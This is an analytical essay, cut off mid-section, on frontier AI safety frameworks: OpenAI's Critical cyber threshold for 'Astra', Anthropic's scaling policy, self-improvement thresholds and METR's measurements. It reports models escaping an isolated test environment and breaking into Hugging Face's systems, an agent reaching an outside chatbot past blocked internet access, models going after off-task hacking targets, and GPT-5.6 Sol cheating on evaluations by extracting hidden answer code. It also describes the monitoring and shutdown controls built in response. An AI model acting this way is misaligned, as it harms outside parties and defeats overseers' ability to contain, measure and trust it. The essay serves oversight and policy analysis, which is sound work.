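*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes five principles Amodei proposed for legislation. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and moderate the pace of the whole industry.

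Amodei says one way to moderate the pace is to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every US developer. It therefore largely answers Anthropic's objection that a careful company loses ground by pausing alone. To address competition from China, Amodei relies on export controls, tighter security for model weights, and action against distillation. Tests would still leave many models in a gray area, which was Anthropic's other objection, and a government agency would have to make the judgment that Anthropic found difficult.

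The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this plan but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would constrain companies. Anthropic already has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. The 2023 promise to pause was at least tied to tests that outsiders could ask about.

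### Calendar rules and capability rules

The 14-day wait is mainly a rule about dates. Once the company finishes training a frontier model, the wait is the same whether the model is slightly better than the last one or far more dangerous. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates without testing what the model knows about biology, and nobody could shorten the wait by training a model to do badly on a test.

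The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast the company develops models. Suppose the company needs each model to build the next and can't work on the next one during the wait.

| Time to build each model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days (13% fewer models a year) | 150 days (40% fewer) | 180 days (50% fewer) |
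| 20 days | 34 days (41% fewer) | 80 days (75% fewer) | 110 days (82% fewer) |

These figures overstate the slowdown, since people and older models can keep working during the wait. But they show why Amodei calls it a speed limit. A 14-day wait makes little difference at an ordinary pace but would matter much more in a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

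Under a calendar rule, the length of the wait has no particular connection to the work that must be done. Two weeks may be more than enough to examine a minor improvement but far too little to understand a model with unfamiliar abilities. Staff may also plan around the date and start using the model when the wait ends, whether or not the safety team has finished. Anthropic's delay to January guards against this by allowing an extension, although the company itself decides whether its progress is good enough.

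A capability rule ties the response more closely to the danger, but it depends on tests that were already inconclusive for Opus 4. The 14-day wait partly shares this problem because it applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". Someone at Anthropic has to decide which models do, and a team in a hurry could describe a new model as a minor update.

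## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and its rules for training and release

Anthropic gave reasons other than a capability threshold when it slowed its work in 2026. That year, an OpenAI model crossed the company's Critical threshold, its highest for cyberattack capability. OpenAI tightened its controls on the model during development and limited what customers could do with it. But the company's two main training pauses followed incidents in which models got around the restrictions meant to contain them. OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the first incident.

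### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels of the 2023 version because they had played no part in the company's decisions. It kept two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

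A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems that are in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only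 a general goal.

For a High cyber model, the framework required security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. It listed no protections for a Critical model, and required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold had a similar gap.

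Staff measure a model with automated tests, whose pass marks they set in advance, and with slower expert studies when they need more evidence. A score above the pass mark is not decisive. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, weighs the scores with everything else it knows and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

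One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It pointed out that AI could make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work. It also said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough to show that safeguards against misuse worked.

### Four announcements in 2026

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Main decision affected |
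|---|---|---|
| February | It treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Safeguards at release |
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Use of the model inside the company |
| August 18 | It has paused some training and will revise the framework | Pace of training |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Customers' access |

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The High threshold determined what protection the model needed at release, as it is meant to under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not have to prove that the model was High before adding the protection, just as Anthropic did not have to prove that Claude Opus 4 was over its weapons threshold.

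OpenAI began applying the threshold to its internal work on August 7. That day, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that takes actions by itself. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organizations test Astra's capabilities.

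On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It did so because of the preliminary results for Astra and a July incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI also planned to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described this plan as a rewrite.

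OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

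Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce answers and actions, rather than adjusting its parameters. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. Suppose a training run spends 60 of 100 units of compute on inference and the rest on adjusting the model. Monitoring all the inference adds 12 units, or 12 percent. If the monitored inference is only a tenth of the company's total compute, monitoring adds 2 percent to that total. Even that is a large expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

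By September 1, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level, and announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026). The designation mainly affected access. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber functions at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. A program for defenders called Daybreak Blue would get them next. AFP reported that the general release, under the name GPT-6 Astra, began two days later.

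### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate studies led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and built working attacks on both.

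These results are impressive, but they do not match the wording of the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system, and based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. This was probably the right way to read the definition, since a company that waited until a model had broken into many kinds of critical system would be acting only after the danger had arrived. Another company with the same results and a product to sell could have read "many" more strictly and classified Astra as High.

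OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. On its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The share that got past the refusals therefore fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. That remaining share matters when a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be:

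1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and a user who gets past the refusals still faces automated filters and checks on suspicious accounts. The calculation still shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical standard, so OpenAI also had to judge what was sufficient.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt

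The April 2025 framework, read literally, required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new requirements, let others continue, and moved the rest to more secure systems one by one. On August 28, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back for future versions of the model.

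OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule: it treated Astra as possibly Critical from August 7, wrote stricter requirements, and had them in place before it made the designation. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI had expected to update the framework first but instead spread its new standards across blog posts, making it hard for outsiders to tell whether they were complete. The framework does not settle the dispute because it doesn't define what counts as specifying a standard, so the length of the halt depended on how quickly OpenAI could write requirements that it judged adequate itself.

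This rule was milder than Anthropic's original promise to pause. A halt that ends when the company finishes a set of standards is much less disruptive than one that might last for years, so the rule was easier to keep. It also gave staff a practical way to sort their work, since experiments that met the new requirements could continue and the others had to be fixed first.

### What the threshold missed

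In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. The model most responsible was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

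OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. At that level, the framework required protection against a model's own misbehavior only before large-scale use inside the company. It also called for security controls during development, but it mostly treated a High model as becoming dangerous when people start to use it. These models caused damage during a test, before people had started to use them.

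OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, in that it did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company had concentrated on models that employees were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin).

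Pachocki's account suggests that capability played some part in the incident. OpenAI decided what to monitor partly by judging how capable each model was, and it misjudged this one. A lower threshold might have helped, and OpenAI has since adopted one. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold is well below Critical and applies to daily research instead of release.

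A measure of ability, however accurate, does not show how a model will behave. After the July incident, OpenAI ran simulations that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets within reach that were not part of the task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra was the more dangerous model by the capability threshold, but it behaved much better on this test. These were OpenAI's own simulations, designed with the incident in mind, so they are modest evidence that Astra would behave as well elsewhere.

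On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The framework allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model with adequate safeguards, as it had just done with GPT-6 Astra, so a capability rating could not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework's broader process could explain it, because OpenAI must also assess whether a capable model might cause harm on its own initiative. The threshold determines which models OpenAI assesses this way, and the result depends on how they behave.

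An agent's behavior also caused the second pause. On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to block its internet access. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work two and a half hours after that. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

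Encouragingly, OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes, whereas in July it took a week. But it was slow to act after the alarm. In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each experiment. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the instruction.

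### A review at each stage

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. The new framework was not among the latest posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page on November 10, and OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation there too.

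The company has instead changed its practice through a series of posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI treats a safety case as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that engineers cannot predict as they can an aircraft's. The company was also working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

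OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model is doing | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
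| Internal deployment | Ordinary work for employees, outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Work for customers | Alignment, filters and investigation afterward |

OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection because it considers alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends, too unreliable at the research stage to prevent harm by itself. The company gives three reasons for treating research so strictly. The models have not finished their safety training. Experiments can be larger than anything a customer would run, such as one in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

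When OpenAI's employees start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Beforehand, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and they replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. They also test how easy the model is to monitor. A model that cheats is easier to catch if it writes out its intention in its reasoning.

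Before release, the company adds tests against deliberate misuse and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also reviews the alarms from internal use to see whether the model's behavior has changed. After release, investigators can look across accounts for people spreading an attack over several of them.

Under the old arrangement, OpenAI could know that a model was High and still have no clear rule for internal experiments with it. Reviewers at each stage now check whether the protections fit what the model is about to do, so a moderately capable model with thousands of copies and loose network controls gets attention that its capability rating alone might not bring. But the reviews have no published pass mark. Outsiders could compare Astra's results with the definition of Critical and argue about the word "many", but they have much less to go on when judging a decision that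 a model is ready for the next stage. Hurried managers could therefore approve a weak safety case without crossing a threshold that outsiders can see.

### Whether the threshold worked

The case for the threshold is that OpenAI applied it against its own commercial interest. The company announced the unwelcome result of its own tests before a product launch. It then stopped Astra work that did not meet its stricter requirements, used compute for monitoring, and withheld the functions that cybersecurity customers probably wanted most. A significant number of Astra experiments were still on hold on August 18.

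OpenAI might have done some of this without the threshold, because it was already responding to the July break-in when it announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. In August it cited both as reasons for slowing down, but in *Path to Astra* it described the two-week training pause as a response to the break-in. The measures that most clearly resulted from the threshold were those specific to Astra: stricter isolation, monitoring of all its tool use, and restricted customer access. They delayed the model by weeks but did not prevent its release.

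The case against the threshold is that it focused attention on release, while the danger arose in training. The best evidence is OpenAI's own conclusion, after a retrospective test, that the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but did not use them in its own research. The 2025 critique had called cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company would probably notice small attacks and could withdraw the model before large ones. That reasoning fails when the company is not monitoring a model in its own laboratory.

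This reading explains July better than the first one does, but it is too harsh on the framework. The Critical threshold did cover development, and it led OpenAI to protect Astra before release. The framework was weak below Critical, where it barely addressed what a model might do during research. A threshold meant to guide release did not cover that range, and OpenAI had no other rule strong enough to do so until after the break-in.

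OpenAI said on November 30 that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now wants limits that its competitors would share.

### Who decides that a model is Critical

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided which safeguards were sufficient. Its framework also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. No outsider could have required it to use its discretion as cautiously as it did with Astra.

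California, which does not trust that discretion, sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. The same week, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside assessors that will get access to unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers.

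In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not criticism as such. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

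The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and on whether OpenAI would notice misbehavior. The threshold was weakest in these areas. OpenAI will still decide for itself whether its next model is High or Critical.

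## Automated AI research as a danger threshold and a company goal

AI self-improvement is the third area of risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI plans to build a model that does AI research, whereas it has no plan to build one that makes biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also call for their strongest safeguards when models can automate research.

The danger of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI warns in its framework that new abilities could then appear faster than people could find and deal with the risks, including losing control of the system.

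### Three companies' thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. The only required response is tighter security. OpenAI also uses the threshold for planning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety work it will need at the Critical threshold.

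OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that AI produces a new generation of model, such as the advance from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If either indicator is met, OpenAI must halt development on the same terms as for a Critical cyber model.

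The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

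The doubling refers to progress, which is different from researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much compute and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring:

(3 × 3)² = 81 times

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a lower threshold that is reached when AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The higher threshold is reached when a model can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. At the higher threshold, Google DeepMind recommends very strong security for model weights, but says the whole field must adopt it.

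### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

According to The Information, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in a livestream in autumn 2025 that the company expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, declared that the company had reached the first goal. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated researcher under the first of the company's three main goals.

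| OpenAI's threshold or goal | What the system does | Role of people | Pace required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Helps each researcher as a good mid-career engineer would | They use it as an assistant | None |
| Intern goal | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | They direct it | None |
| Researcher goal | Advances deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements" | They supervise it | None |
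| Critical, leading sign | Does research better than human scientists | None specified | None |
| Critical, lagging sign | Produces a new generation of model | None specified | Five times that of 2024, for several months |

The intern goal and the High threshold describe nearly the same thing. The main difference is that an intern has to complete certain tasks, while a High model has to make a difference to every researcher. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using coding agents every day, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labor. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

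OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its models had also reached High in self-improvement. That rating might have changed little, because High in self-improvement requires only security controls that OpenAI already had to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol for its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher overlaps only partly with its Critical threshold. A supervised system with the skill of an ordinary scientist could meet the goal without being superhuman. But the threshold's lagging sign, faster model development, applies whether or not people supervise the work. If thousands of copies of that system cut the time for a new model generation to a fifth, OpenAI would cross the Critical threshold by achieving its goal. It would probably cross Anthropic's twofold threshold well before that.

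OpenAI has not committed to pursuing full self-improvement. The company writes that it does not yet know how to get there safely, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. It also calls progress toward aligned self-improvement important to its mission.

The framework came out in April 2025, about six months before the livestream, but there is no evidence that OpenAI derived the goal from the threshold. The Information calls automated research a longtime "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, so the goal and the threshold probably both grew out of an older ambition. This differs from the levee case, in which towns built levees to a number meant for insurance maps, because automated research was both dangerous and desirable from the start.

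### Twofold and fivefold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that a fivefold acceleration is too late a signal and that Anthropic's twofold one is better. At five times the old pace, six months would bring 30 months of progress before OpenAI had to act, compared with 12 months of progress at twice the pace. The critique adds that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement or says how many months "several" means.

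These objections are fair, but the two thresholds trigger different responses. Anthropic's requires much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, and reports that an outside expert reviews. It does not require a halt, as OpenAI's does, so it makes sense to set it lower. The weakness in OpenAI's framework is the missing step between the High security controls and a halt.

### Measuring a doubling

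Anthropic did not find a twofold acceleration attributable to AI for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR's best estimate was slightly less than a doubling, but that estimate depended heavily on the method.

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
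| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, adding other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR, range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The Opus figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than the Haiku estimate because METR included models Anthropic had not released. The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

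The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose an index of ability now rises 19 points a year, up from 10 in the baseline period and 12 over three earlier model generations. Growth is 1.9 times as fast by the first comparison and about 1.6 times as fast by the second, while Anthropic's policy requires a doubling by both.

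The policy is more lenient about the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose by 90 percent, AI alone would account for:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

That falls short of a doubling, but the policy requires only that AI's contribution to the total be plausibly substantial.

Informed people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.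 According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also said that none of its current models had been found to exceed the threshold and that it had not always recognized past accelerations immediately.

Skeptics, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind speaking for themselves, questioned the rigor of METR's report or attributed Anthropic's gains to its rapidly growing spending on compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

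Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contributions, so any bias in Claude's favor would raise the figure.

Even an accurate share would not settle whether progress had doubled. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of:

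1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude would have to take on half of the work to double the pace in this way. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power. Employees' estimates are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

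### How to count cheating

A much simpler measurement can also depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

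| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30 percent of the tasks, so tasks of this length are beyond its 50 percent time horizon. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 percent, so they are within the horizon. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, it succeeds on three out of six, so they are exactly at the horizon.

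METR called none of its three results robust. Its tasks take people at most about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

A rule restricting models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring, but would have applied under either alternative. The critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes a halt at two months, or about 350 working hours. The model's horizon is 3 percent of that limit under the usual scoring and more than three-quarters of it if cheating counts as success. A fixed number would be clearer than OpenAI's definition, but someone would still have to decide how to score the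 test.

The right scoring rule may depend on the purpose. A company that wants a useful researcher should count cheating as failure, because a faked result does not advance its research. An evaluator looking for danger has more reason to consider the higher scores that come from counting cheating as success, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. A company's incentives favor the opposite choices, because it benefits from a high score when it announces progress toward a goal and from a low score when a high one would bring restrictions.

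### The conflict of interest

Researchers who succeed in automating AI research may have to stop their own work as a result. At OpenAI, this would give them or their managers a reason to interpret "superhuman" strictly, or to wait another month before agreeing that an acceleration had lasted several months. The company gained publicity by announcing that it had an automated intern, but classifying a model as Critical could delay the automated researcher it wants by 2028.

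Anthropic's record gives some reason for concern. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an older threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the threshold is now the ability to replace its entire research staff. This was not simply a retreat, because Anthropic kept a separate threshold for misaligned AI that covers some of the same danger. In a later filing for investors, it said it was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

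But Anthropic also invited METR to examine its unreleased models and disclosed an unwelcome possibility shortly before selling shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, but Anthropic had no obvious need to give outsiders so much access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help other developers go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

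The best reply to the charge of conflict is that a company should apply its strictest safeguards to what it is trying to build, just as a company building a nuclear reactor designs the containment for the reactor it intends to run. If the goal has a date, the safety team also knows when its work must be ready. Google DeepMind adds that a developer can use its own progress as evidence, since Google DeepMind does not expect others to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on alignment.

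This justifies having the threshold, but not letting the builders decide alone when they have crossed it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. METR's June evaluation provided some outside accountability at OpenAI, although OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

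People also disagree about what the threshold should restrict. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, argues that people must keep practical control over how AI develops its successors, but that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice and not dangerous in itself. On this view, a faster pace is no reason for alarm if the supervision is real. But supervision takes time, and a fivefold acceleration would leave reviewers a fifth as long to examine each new generation.

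A halt on one model might not slow research much either. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59 percent, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The total fell only about 2 percent, by calculation from OpenAI's figures. That was acceptable when the concern was Astra's hacking ability, but a halt meant to limit how fast the whole company improves its models has to cover the other models too.

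## OpenAI's proposal to set shared limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's researchers had tracked this score for years and worked to lower it, because a lower score means a better model. The proposal would turn a research target into a safety threshold, whereas in most of the earlier cases people took a number set for protection and used it for something else.

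### Predicting the next word

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model has read the word "The", the sentence continues "river flooded the town", and each word is one token. The model gives "river" a probability of 10 percent, and then gives "flooded" 25 percent, "the" 80 percent and "town" 50 percent. Its score is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed:

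log-perplexity = −(ln 0.10 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.50) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.16

For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token and so on, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

*Heaven knows I'm perplexed now*, a short note on the measure, explains that log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss and that perplexity is its exponential. A perplexity of 3.16 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Testers use held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model can't memorize it.

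A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a computer can store expected tokens in short codes and unexpected ones in longer codes. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the average number of bits needed per token.

### Pachocki's essay

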